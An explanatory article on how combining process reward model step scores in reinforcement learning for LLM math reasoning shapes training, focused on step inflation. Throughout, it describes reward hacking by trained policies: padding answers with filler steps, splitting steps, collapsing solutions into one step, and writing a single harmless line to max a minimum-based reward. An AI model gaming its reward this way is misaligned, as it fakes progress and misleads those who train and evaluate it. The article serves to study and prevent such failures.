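# How combining step scores shapes what a model learns: step inflation in reinforcement learning with process rewards

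## What are step scores, and how do they become a training signal?

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out their working and then giving an answer. Developers improve that working with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The simplest kind is an outcome reward, usually 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. An outcome reward does not show where a failed attempt went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that provides some of this information by scoring every step of the working, usually between 0 and 1.

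A PRM gives each step a score, but the training algorithm maximizes a single quantity. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the scores into that quantity, so it determines what the model is rewarded for. Under the most common rule, which adds the scores, a model can increase its reward just by writing more steps. Growth in the number of steps for this reason is called step inflation. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

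Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing the next step. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

### Cutting an answer into steps

Take a small problem. Three shirts cost 20 euros each, the shop takes 10% off the shirts, and delivery costs 5 euros. What does the order cost? A policy might answer as follows, with an invented PRM score after each step:

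1. Three shirts cost 3 × 20 = 60 euros. (0.9)
2. The discount is 10% of 60, which is 6 euros. (0.8)
3. That leaves 60 − 6 = 56 euros. (0.4)
4. Adding delivery gives 56 + 5 = 61 euros. (0.9)

Step 3 is wrong because 60 − 6 is 54. The correct total is 59. Step 4 does correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and its high score is realistic because labelling schemes differ. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that some schemes let a step count as correct after an earlier mistake, while others mark everything after the first mistake as incorrect.

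A PRM needs a way to identify where one step ends and the next begins. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, list the usual methods: rules that detect boundaries, a strict output format, or special tokens. A blank line often marks the boundary. All of these methods rely on formatting, which the policy writes, so the same derivation can have four steps or seven with no change in the mathematics.

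### How a PRM learns to score

A PRM starts as a language model. Developers replace or repurpose its output so that it emits one number at the end of each step, then train it on solutions whose steps already have labels. With label $y_k$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) and score $r_k$ for step $k$ of $n$, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[\, y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k) \,\right],$$

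which is small when good steps score near 1 and bad steps near 0. Everything then depends on where the labels come from.

People can label steps by hand. The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) used to train its PRM in two stages, first only a new output layer and then the whole model. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, it cuts the solution off after that step and has another model, the completer, finish the problem eight times. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight continuations reaches the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that do, so three successes in eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. Doing this for every step of a long solution is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by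 Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution, keeps whichever half must contain the first error, and repeats.

A human label records whether a step is correct, while a label from continuations records whether the right answer can still be reached from that step. A good completer given step 3 of the shirt problem might notice the mistake, correct it to 54 and finish with the right answer, 59, so the wrong step would get a hard label of 1. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on different kinds of labels, using ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached a combined accuracy score of 56.5, while one trained on 860,000 samples with continuation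 labels reached 40.1. Training on the same 860,000 samples with labels from a language model acting as judge gave 46.5.

The order reversed when the team used the PRMs to pick the best of eight finished answers. The PRM trained on continuation labels picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The gaps are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. Still, a PRM can seem adequate at picking answers while being poor at distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

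Label noise has persisted in later work. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) still builds its labels from continuations, and human checkers corrected 46 of 450, about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers questions that need document search, used labels written by a language model, and a human audit of 50 solutions agreed with them 84% of the time. In a second audit, a frontier model's agreement with the labels was high on steps that give an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement was close to chance on steps of pure reasoning (0.12), where the labeller had to judge whether the step added anything new and useful. The 0.12 figure is uncertain because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit.

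A step score usually measures either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed after it. Neither measures how much the step contributes. A true remark that leads nowhere is correct and leaves the chance of success roughly unchanged, so it can score well under either meaning. A step that scores well but does nothing to solve the problem is a filler step.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* points out that earlier work had never formally defined step correctness, and proposes two axioms: if every step is correct, the answer is correct, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. The second axiom is an idealisation. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand, they found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, and the share was larger for harder problems.

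### Return, baseline and advantage

Reinforcement learning does not usually judge a step by its own reward alone, because a step also affects what comes after it. It uses the return, the reward counted from that step to the end of the rollout:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,n-t} r_n .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum, and the four steps of the shirt answer have returns of 3.0, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9.

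A return of 1.3 means little until one knows what the policy normally collects from the same point. That expectation is the baseline,

$$b_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t \,\right],$$

where $s_t$ stands for the problem and the steps written so far. In practice it has to be estimated, and algorithms differ mostly in how they do it. Subtracting it gives the advantage:

$$A_t = G_t - b_t .$$

Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. If the policy's average total reward from the start of step 3 is 1.5, the wrong subtraction has an advantage of −0.2 and becomes less common. If that average is 1.1, the same wrong subtraction has an advantage of +0.2 and becomes more common.

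Two algorithms dominate the work on step scores. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It estimates the baseline with a learned value function, in language-model work typically a second network about as large as the policy. It also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then maximises the average of

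$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right),$$

with $\varepsilon$ at, say, 0.2. Once a well-rewarded action has become 20% more likely, that sample offers no gain from pushing it further.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value network. The policy answers the same question many times (64 in that work), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. With outcome rewards, each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the rollout gets that advantage. If two rollouts out of four are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. This is still a standard form, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) starts from it, using a rule-based checker to give each rollout one reward.

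*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step scores. It takes the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in the group, normalises each score with them, and sets the advantage at any point of rollout $i$ to the sum over the steps from there on:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}} .$$

Both algorithms work on tokens, the word fragments a language model writes one at a time, so implementers assign each step's score to the step's last token and give the other tokens zero. Many also combine the step scores with other terms. Gao and colleagues' objective, for example, adds weighted step scores to the outcome reward and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

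### Ranking answers and training the policy

Researchers use step scores for two jobs, and they have tended to combine them differently in each.

The older use of step scores is to rank answers. A model writes several complete answers, the PRM scores the steps of each, and a rule combines each answer's scores into one number so that the highest-scoring answer can be chosen. The rule is usually the minimum or the product. Wang and colleagues ranked 256 candidates per problem by their lowest step score. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores, and so does *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), where each score is the probability that the step contains no error. Both rules are based on the idea that a chain of reasoning fails if any step fails.

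*PRISM* (2026) is one exception. It ranks by something closer to a mean, the proportion of steps that a verifier marks correct, with partial credit for neutral ones. The verifier's judgment of the final answer overrides this, so a wrong answer scores below 0.3 and a right one at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the rule for combining scores should depend on how the labels were made. If a score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last step's score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying such estimates makes little sense because they depend on one another. Their tests supported this. Ranking by the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product and the minimum worked better with human or judge labels.

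Step scores can also train the policy, in which case reinforcement learning adds them by default. *Math-Shepherd* takes the minimum score for ranking, but for training it runs PPO with a reward at the end of each step, and PPO's return sums these rewards. This worked at least at the scale of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training on outcome scores alone reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

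A ranking rule chooses among existing answers without changing the model that wrote them, so a flaw in the rule only causes some bad picks. A training rule changes what the model writes next, so if it rewards something too much, the next batch of rollouts will contain more of it.

### Where the sum came from

Summing rewards is a much older practice than using PRMs. General reinforcement learning defines the return as a sum of rewards, discounted or not, and Schulman and colleagues built PPO's advantage on that definition. They tested PPO on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. Summing suits such tasks because the designer chooses rewards whose total measures success. Points in a game add up to the final score. A controller that gets 1 for every moment it keeps a pole upright gets the highest total by keeping it upright longest, and a maze-runner that loses 1 per move does best by getting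 out quickly.

Each PRM score rates one step, and nobody designed the scores to have a meaningful total or set out to maximise one. The sum comes from the reinforcement learning algorithms. *DeepSeekMath* defines it in a single sentence, without arguing for it over the alternatives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats that definition, and the survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, writes the objective for step-level rewards as the expected sum over steps.

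*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gave early evidence that rewarding good reasoning could work better than rewarding right answers. It found that reinforcement learning against a reward model outperformed reinforcement learning on final-answer correctness. But the experiment compared kinds of feedback, so it doesn't show that adding step scores is better than combining them another way. Cheng and colleagues, who call the summed form "canonical", noticed that step scores were combined by taking the minimum for ranking but by summing for training. This mismatch led them to train on the lowest step score instead.

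### Four rules and one example

Four aggregation rules cover most of what researchers have tried or proposed. For the shirt answer, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, they give:

| Rule | Formula | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$ | 3.0 |
| Mean | $(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n)/n$ | 0.75 |
| Minimum | $\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ | 0.4 |
| Product | $r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$ | 0.26 |

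The sum of the step scores is the undiscounted return from step 1. If each score were the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product would be the probability that the whole chain is correct.

A policy can change its score under these rules by laying out its reasoning differently, even if the reasoning is no better. Three edits to the shirt answer cover the main ways it can do this.

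Padding adds filler steps or repeats existing ones. Here the policy inserts two fillers after step 2, such as "We should keep this discount in mind" and "We can now apply it to the price", each scoring 0.95. Splitting divides the same content into more steps. Step 1 becomes "One shirt costs 20 euros" and "So three shirts cost 60 euros", each scoring 0.9. Merging combines several steps into one. Steps 2 and 3 become "The discount is 6 euros, which leaves 56 euros", which contains the mistake and scores 0.4.

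| Version | Step scores |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Padding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.95, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Splitting | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Merging | 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 |

A real PRM scores each step based on everything before it, so an edit could also change the scores of later steps. The example holds those later scores fixed. In all four versions, the subtraction is still wrong and the answer is 61 euros.

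## Why does adding up step scores pay for extra steps, and has it happened?

The step scores of the shirt answer add up to 3.0. Padding it with two sentences of filler raises the sum by 1.9, to 4.9, and splitting step 1 in two raises it by 0.9, to 3.9. Merging steps lowers the sum to 2.2. Correcting the subtraction mistake would raise step 3's score from 0.4 to 0.9, which increases the sum by only 0.5, to 3.5.

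### One more step always pays

Each step the policy adds raises the sum by that step's score, so the policy gains from adding any step with a positive score, even a bad one. Writing out the wrong subtraction a second time would add another 0.4. Splitting a step raises the sum whenever the pieces' scores add up to more than the original step's score. For example, two mediocre pieces at 0.5 each total 1.0, more than one good step at 0.9.

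Subtracting a baseline doesn't cancel the gain, although the baseline rises as the policy learns to pad. Let $V$ be the return the policy expects from its current point in the answer, and suppose that a filler step with score $s$ has no effect on how the rest goes. If the policy writes the filler and then carries on as before, its return is $s + V$. The filler's advantage is

$$A_{\text{filler}} = (s + V) - V = s .$$

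More filler steps make $V$ larger, but $V$ cancels out of the difference. The tenth filler step in a row has the same advantage as the first, so training keeps making filler steps more likely until something other than the step scores stops it.

In Pan and colleagues' objective, the sum runs up to a horizon equal to the maximum response length. If the scores are positive and the reward includes nothing else, only that length limits the total, which favours very short steps. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a response can fit about 50 filler steps of 20 tokens each, which total 45 if each scores 0.9. It can fit 256 filler steps of four tokens each, which total 77 even if each gets only 0.3 from the PRM. A policy that has reached the length limit can therefore still increase its reward by writing shorter and worse steps.

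Errors in the PRM explain part of the trouble with summing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the trouble to these errors: adding up the scores amplifies them, and the policy exploits steps whose scores are too high. But even a PRM that judged correctness perfectly would give full marks to a true filler step such as "Sixty is an even number", so a better PRM wouldn't remove the incentive to add steps.

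Cheng and colleagues also point to a stability problem. When step scores are summed, the range of possible returns depends on the number of steps as well as the range of the scores. With scores between 0 and 1, a four-step answer has a return between 0 and 4, while a hundred-step answer can reach 100. The algorithm therefore has to estimate a baseline for returns that keep growing as the policy pads its answers with more steps.

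### What pushes back

Developers rarely train on step scores alone, and the other terms in the objective offer some resistance. Take the outcome reward, with weight $w$. Suppose that $n$ fillers lower the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta p$. Padding still pays as long as

$$n s > w\,\Delta p .$$

If the fillers don't affect the rest of the working, $\Delta p$ is close to zero and the outcome reward does almost nothing to discourage them. If they always make the answer wrong, the policy loses at most $w$. Gao and colleagues weighted the outcome reward at 5 and the step scores at 1, so six fillers scoring 0.9 each add 5.4 to the total reward, more than the 5 a correct answer adds.

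The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler) charges the policy for text that a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training, would be unlikely to write. If the reference model would write a certain filler with probability $p$ and the policy now always writes it, the charge is $\beta \ln(1/p)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. The filler pays for itself when

$$s > \beta \ln(1/p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > e^{-s/\beta} .$$

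Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. A filler step scoring 0.9 then raises the net reward if the reference model would write it more than about once in 8,000 opportunities, and many stock phrases meet that threshold. Repeating a line should incur an even smaller penalty, because a language model tends to give a line a high probability after several copies of it.

Discounting puts a ceiling on the return that filler steps can build up. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, inserting a filler step with score $s$ delays all later rewards by one step, so the return from that point changes from $V$ to $s + \gamma V$. This is an increase only while $V$ is below $s/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $s$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.9. But discounting also shrinks the outcome reward. At the same discount factor, a correct answer 30 steps away counts for about 4% of its value, so the opening steps get almost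 no credit for leading to it.

A tight token limit caps the number of steps. Fillers also use up tokens needed for the solution, so a policy that pads too early runs out of room before it reaches an answer. This helps only if the policy loses more reward by missing the answer than it gains from the fillers, so the inequality with $w$ applies again.

### Negative scores reverse the incentive

The argument so far relies on positive scores. The range from 0 to 1 is a convention, and subtracting a constant $c$ from every score would leave the PRM's ranking of steps intact. It would change the sum, however, to

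$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (r_k - c) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \; - \; cn ,$$

and a filler would pay only if it scored above $c$. In a task where every attempt has the same number of steps, $cn$ is the same for all of them and the constant makes no difference. In reasoning the policy chooses $n$, so the position of zero decides whether it gains from more steps or from fewer.

| Version of the shirt answer | Sum of scores | Sum after subtracting 0.5 from each | Sum after subtracting 1 from each |
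|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Padding | 4.9 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Splitting | 3.9 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| Merging | 2.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Mistake corrected | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Subtracting 0.5 shrinks the gain from padding, but padding still raises the total most. Subtracting 1 makes every score zero or negative. Merging then scores higher than padding, and correcting the mistake scores higher than both, which is what a trainer would want. But an answer with no steps would total 0, higher than anything else in that column. The pole-balancing controller and the maze-runner also differ in the sign of their per-step rewards, which their designers chose to suit the task.

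Some training methods shift step scores so that zero falls in the middle of the range. *PRPO* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from each score and divides by 0.289, the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A filler step scored 0.95 then counts as about +1.6, and the wrong subtraction, scored 0.4, as about −0.3. *PRPO* uses these centred scores as advantages without summing them. It still concludes that even perfectly estimated process rewards are unsafe on their own, so it ties them to an outcome reward. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step score before summing, so a step below that average counts against the answer.

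When step scores can be positive or negative, a policy can also raise its total by stopping before steps that risk a negative score. Cheng and colleagues' PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, and when they summed the step scores, the policy learned to write high-scoring preliminary thinking and leave out the solution.

In two experiments, policies learned to answer in a single step. In the first, Cheng and colleagues had rescaled the step rewards so that their total no longer grew with the number of steps. They then tried subtracting a baseline from each step's reward, equal to the average step reward of the other answers in the group. Suppose two answers each total 0.4, one in a single step and the other in four, and the baseline is 0.1. After the subtraction, the one-step answer scores 0.3 and the four-step answer scores 0. The policy learned to write a single step with an excessive number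 of tokens, so the PRM had no separate steps to score.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, got the same result from a different formula. Their PRM marked each step right or wrong, and each of an answer's $K$ steps earned $+1/K$ or $-1/K$. The algorithm subtracted the mean $\mu$ of all step rewards in the group, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and summed. If every step is right, the total from the first step is

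$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1/K - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma} ,$$

which falls as $K$ rises whenever $\mu$ is positive. In a group where the typical answer has five correct steps, $\mu$ is 0.2. A five-step answer then totals zero, and a one-step answer totals $0.8/\sigma$. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that marked its steps with tags, put whole solutions inside a single tag. This happened even though the summed term carried a weight of only 0.2, with the remaining 0.8 on the PRM's verdict on the whole answer. The term also brought little benefit: average accuracy on three benchmarks was 41.19% with it and 41.13% with the verdict alone.

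### The first detailed account of padding

Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models that rank answers well also help when training a policy. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on mathematics questions, sampling eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions per batch. The PRM started from the same model. It was trained on hard labels derived from continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations.

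One run used the outcome reward alone. A second added the score of an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the final answer is right, and a third added the PRM's step scores, summed in the usual way. The accuracies below are for the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling picks each token at random according to its probability.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
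|---|---|---|
| None | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward and outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Outcome reward and summed step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |

The outcome reward model made practically no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that it adds nothing when the true correctness of each answer is already available. Training with the summed step scores cut accuracy to less than half that of the untrained model. The last row also understates the drop, because it shows the policy after one epoch (a single pass through the training questions), while the other rows with training show it after five. The team chose an early epoch for the last row because accuracy deteriorated badly later.

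Greedy decoding normally does better than sampling, as it does in the first three rows, but it did worse in the last row, after training on summed step scores. A plausible explanation is that padding had become the most probable continuation, so the model reached a solution only when it sampled something else.

As accuracy fell, the length of the answers and the number of steps rose steeply. Neither changed much in the run with only the outcome reward. Gao and colleagues print one of the padded answers, to a question asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", with no mathematics in any of them. The PRM scored them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, for a total of 4.78, which is almost as much as the reward for a correct answer. By the end, each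 step had shrunk to a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20.

The return for this answer was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a correct answer adds at most 5, so the answer must have had more than 140 steps.

The start and end of the answer went wrong for different reasons. The PRM failed at the start by giving high scores to headings without content. At the end, it gave meaningless steps low scores, but the sum still counted each one as a gain. A rule that gave no reward for a step scored 0.12 would have removed the second problem without changing the PRM.

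Gao and colleagues then tested the reward without any training, by padding a correct solution by hand and comparing the returns. In their example, Tom has 220 baseball cards and wants to keep at least half and share the rest equally among five brothers, so he keeps 110. One test added nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the solution, another repeated a step from the middle several times, and a third repeated the last sentence, "The answer is: 110". With summed step scores, the nonsense steps and the repeated middle step both produced far higher returns than the clean solution. Padding therefore raised the return before PPO had updated anything, so an accident of the training run can't be the explanation.

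The team also ran these tests with a length penalty, which deducts something for every step. The penalized score still rewarded the added nonsense and the repeated middle step, and it also favoured repeating the last sentence once there were enough copies. This fits the arithmetic of subtracting a constant, because a deduction smaller than the typical filler step's score reduces the gain from each filler step but doesn't remove it. A larger deduction starts to penalize useful steps.

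The experiment trained only one small policy on plain summed scores, with one PRM of the same size. Still, there is good reason to blame the summing and not just a weak PRM, because the same PRM no longer ruined training once the team capped its scores or took differences between them.

### Summed rewards that did help

Two well-known earlier papers also summed step rewards, and both reported gains. In *Math-Shepherd*, step-by-step PPO improved both LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. LLaMA2-7B rose from 66.6% to 73.2% on GSM8K and from 19.2% to 21.6% on MATH, while PPO with an outcome reward model reached 70.8% and 20.8%. *DeepSeekMath* used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and GRPO with step scores outperformed GRPO with one score per answer on both benchmarks it plotted.

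The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why these policies didn't fill their answers with nonsense. Both teams used a coefficient of 0.04, lower than the 0.1 that failed to stop the padding in Gao and colleagues' run. If the rewards are on the same scale, a filler step that scores 0.9 would gain more reward than it loses to the penalty as long as the reference model would write it more than about once in six billion opportunities.

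Other settings look more important. *Math-Shepherd* limited sequences to 512 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps 25 ordinary steps. Its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy, was very low. It started at 0.0000001 for Mistral-7B and declined from there, compared with 0.000001 for Gao and colleagues' small model. *DeepSeekMath* used the higher rate in its main run, but it limited answers to 1,024 tokens and subtracted the group average from the step scores, so a filler step added reward only if it scored above average. Gao and colleagues also tried this kind of normalisation, but in their run it only delayed the collapse. That suggests the length of training also matters, and that a run stopped early enough may show the benefit of step scores without the padding.

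The quality of the PRM may have helped. *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* built their PRMs from 7-billion-parameter models, which may score nonsense closer to zero than a 1.5-billion-parameter model does. But size alone isn't enough protection, because Cheng and colleagues' PRM also had 7 billion parameters, and their training runs that summed step scores collapsed within 25 steps.

*Math-Shepherd* doesn't report how many steps its policies wrote after reinforcement learning, so mild padding could have gone unnoticed. One result suggests that the PRM became less reliable on the trained policy's answers. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among Mistral-7B's answers with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the PRM gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to the policy having improved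 too much for the PRM to judge its answers well. Exploitation of the PRM could produce the same pattern, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two explanations. On GSM8K, the PRM still beat the majority vote after training, which is evidence against serious exploitation there.

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, is a clearer case of summing without an obvious incentive to pad. Cui and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Its PRM learns from final answers alone, an approach that *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested with 33,000 mathematics problems and eight solutions to each. Adding step labels to that training brought no further improvement. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), which applies the idea to machine translation, spells out what the resulting rewards mean. At each point $k$ the model implies an expected outcome reward $q_k$ for the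 text so far, and the reward for a step is the change in that expectation. When the algorithm adds these changes from step $t$ onwards, the terms in between cancel:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{n} (q_k - q_{k-1}) = q_n - q_{t-1} .$$

When each step's score is the change in expected outcome, adding up the scores doesn't reward extra steps. A correct step that leaves the expected outcome unchanged scores zero, and splitting a step in two doesn't change the total if the expected outcome at the end stays the same. A sum does reward extra steps when each score rates a step or a position, and the rating is positive whether or not the step made progress.

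PRIME has other safeguards. It keeps updating the PRM on new rollouts during training, using only whether their answers are right, so a trick that raises the PRM's rewards without producing right answers should become less effective over time. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME also combines the step rewards with outcome rewards, comparing each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

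In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, and a model trained from it with PRIME averaged 48.9%. SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from the same base on outcome rewards alone, averaged 48.0%. PRIME's summed rewards evidently did no harm, but the comparison doesn't show that they added much.

### Few step counts since

There are very few more recent measurements of step counts under a plain sum, partly because researchers turned to other methods. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) notes that interest in process rewards declined after outcome rewards alone began to give strong results. It attributes the decline to the limited accuracy of PRMs and their vulnerability to reward hacking. Researchers who kept using PRMs often changed the formula. For example, one baseline in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) averages the step scores,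 combines the average with the correctness of the answer and gives the policy a single reward at the end.

Several later reports of reward hacking provide little evidence about the effects of summing step scores. For example, Rahman and colleagues saw policies break simple operations into needless sub-steps, but the reward the policies exploited included the fraction of correct steps, not a sum.

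*ExpRL* (2026) is unusual in publishing the distribution of step counts before and after training with process rewards, and the count fell. Its starting policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already divided its answers with rows of hash marks, which the team used as step boundaries. After training, many answers had one such divider or none. *ExpRL* attributes this mainly to a length limit imposed during training, because a run without the limit kept a much broader spread of step counts. That run also used a different version of the starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. Even so, it shows that a length limit can lower the step count, so a drop may not reflect how the step scores are combined.

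A striking recent failure also involved no sum. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on competition problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. They defined the reward for a whole answer according to what each PRM was built to measure. For Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, it was the last step's score. For Qwen's PRM, which looks for the first mistake, it was the lowest step score. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only a single line saying it would solve the problem step by step. Taking the minimum allowed one harmless sentence to score as high as a perfect solution. That sentence could have earned at most 1 under a sum, so the policy would have had reason to keep writing.

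In a separate test in the same work, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model make existing solutions wordier without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell by only 0.01 with the Qwen PRM and 0.03 with the Skywork PRM. Their sample edits lengthen the wording inside a step but leave the number of steps unchanged. So these PRMs do not noticeably reward wordier steps, and a policy trained on the sum of their scores would gain by writing more steps but would gain little by writing longer ones.

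## Does averaging or normalising remove the incentive?

The simplest repair is to divide the sum by the number of steps and train on the mean. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, averages its step scores so that a longer rollout earns nothing extra for its length. If an answer has $n$ steps with mean score $m$, adding a step with score $s$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{nm + s}{n+1} - m = \frac{s - m}{n+1} .$$

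An extra step raises the mean exactly when it scores above the current mean. Averaging therefore removes the incentive to add low-scoring steps. For example, repeating the wrong subtraction in the shirt answer lowers its mean from 0.75 to 0.68. However, a model can still raise the mean by adding filler steps that score above it.

| Version of the shirt answer | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.75 |
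| Padding | 4.9 | 0.82 |
| Splitting | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Merging | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Mistake corrected | 3.5 | 0.88 |

Unlike the sum, the mean correctly ranks the corrected answer above the padded one. But that ranking depends on how much filler the policy writes. Seven filler steps scoring 0.95 each raise the uncorrected answer's mean slightly above the corrected answer's, even though the uncorrected answer still gives the total as 61 euros.

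### Diluting a bad step

Suppose that one step scores $b$ and all the others score $g$, which is higher. The mean is then

$$g - \frac{g-b}{n} .$$

The policy can reduce the bad step's effect on the mean by fixing the step, which raises $b$, or by writing more steps, which raises $n$. The second option, dilution, is the main weakness of the mean. With $g$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.4, the bad step lowers the mean by 0.125 in a four-step answer and by 0.0125 in a forty-step one.

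Leaving out a low-scoring step also raises the mean. Without its third step, the shirt answer has a mean of 0.87, although it no longer explains where 56 came from. If a PRM gives difficult steps lower scores, averaging rewards the policy for skipping them. In the extreme case, an answer of one safe sentence scored 0.98 has a mean of 0.98.

Averages have this problem even when the policy can't change the number of items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists that a judge applies to an answer. The usual reward is a weighted mean of the criteria met, so a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easy ones. If the critical criterion has weight 5 and five easy ones have weight 1 each, an answer that meets only the critical criterion and an answer that meets only the easy ones both score 0.5. The policy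 has more room to compensate in this way with step scores, because it also writes the easy steps.

The mean can still be a reasonable rule for ranking finished answers, because they can't change in response to it. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the product, minimum, maximum and mean for this purpose and found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. It still chose the minimum, because one error invalidates a proof.

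### Why small gains matter

With GRPO, the incentive to pad can stay strong even though each extra step moves the mean less than the one before. GRPO divides differences in reward by the standard deviation within the group, so a tiny difference can produce a large advantage when the answers are otherwise alike.

Rahman and colleagues ran into step inflation with a reward of this kind. With $k$ of $n$ steps marked correct and a PRM verdict $y$ of 0 or 1 on the whole answer, the reward for a properly formatted answer was

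$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y .$$

The fraction $k/n$ is the mean of scores that are all 0 or 1. During training, both the reward and the average number of steps rose steadily. The policy used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, when it spread simple additions over several lines. Averaging gave the lowest accuracy of the ways of using step scores that the team compared.

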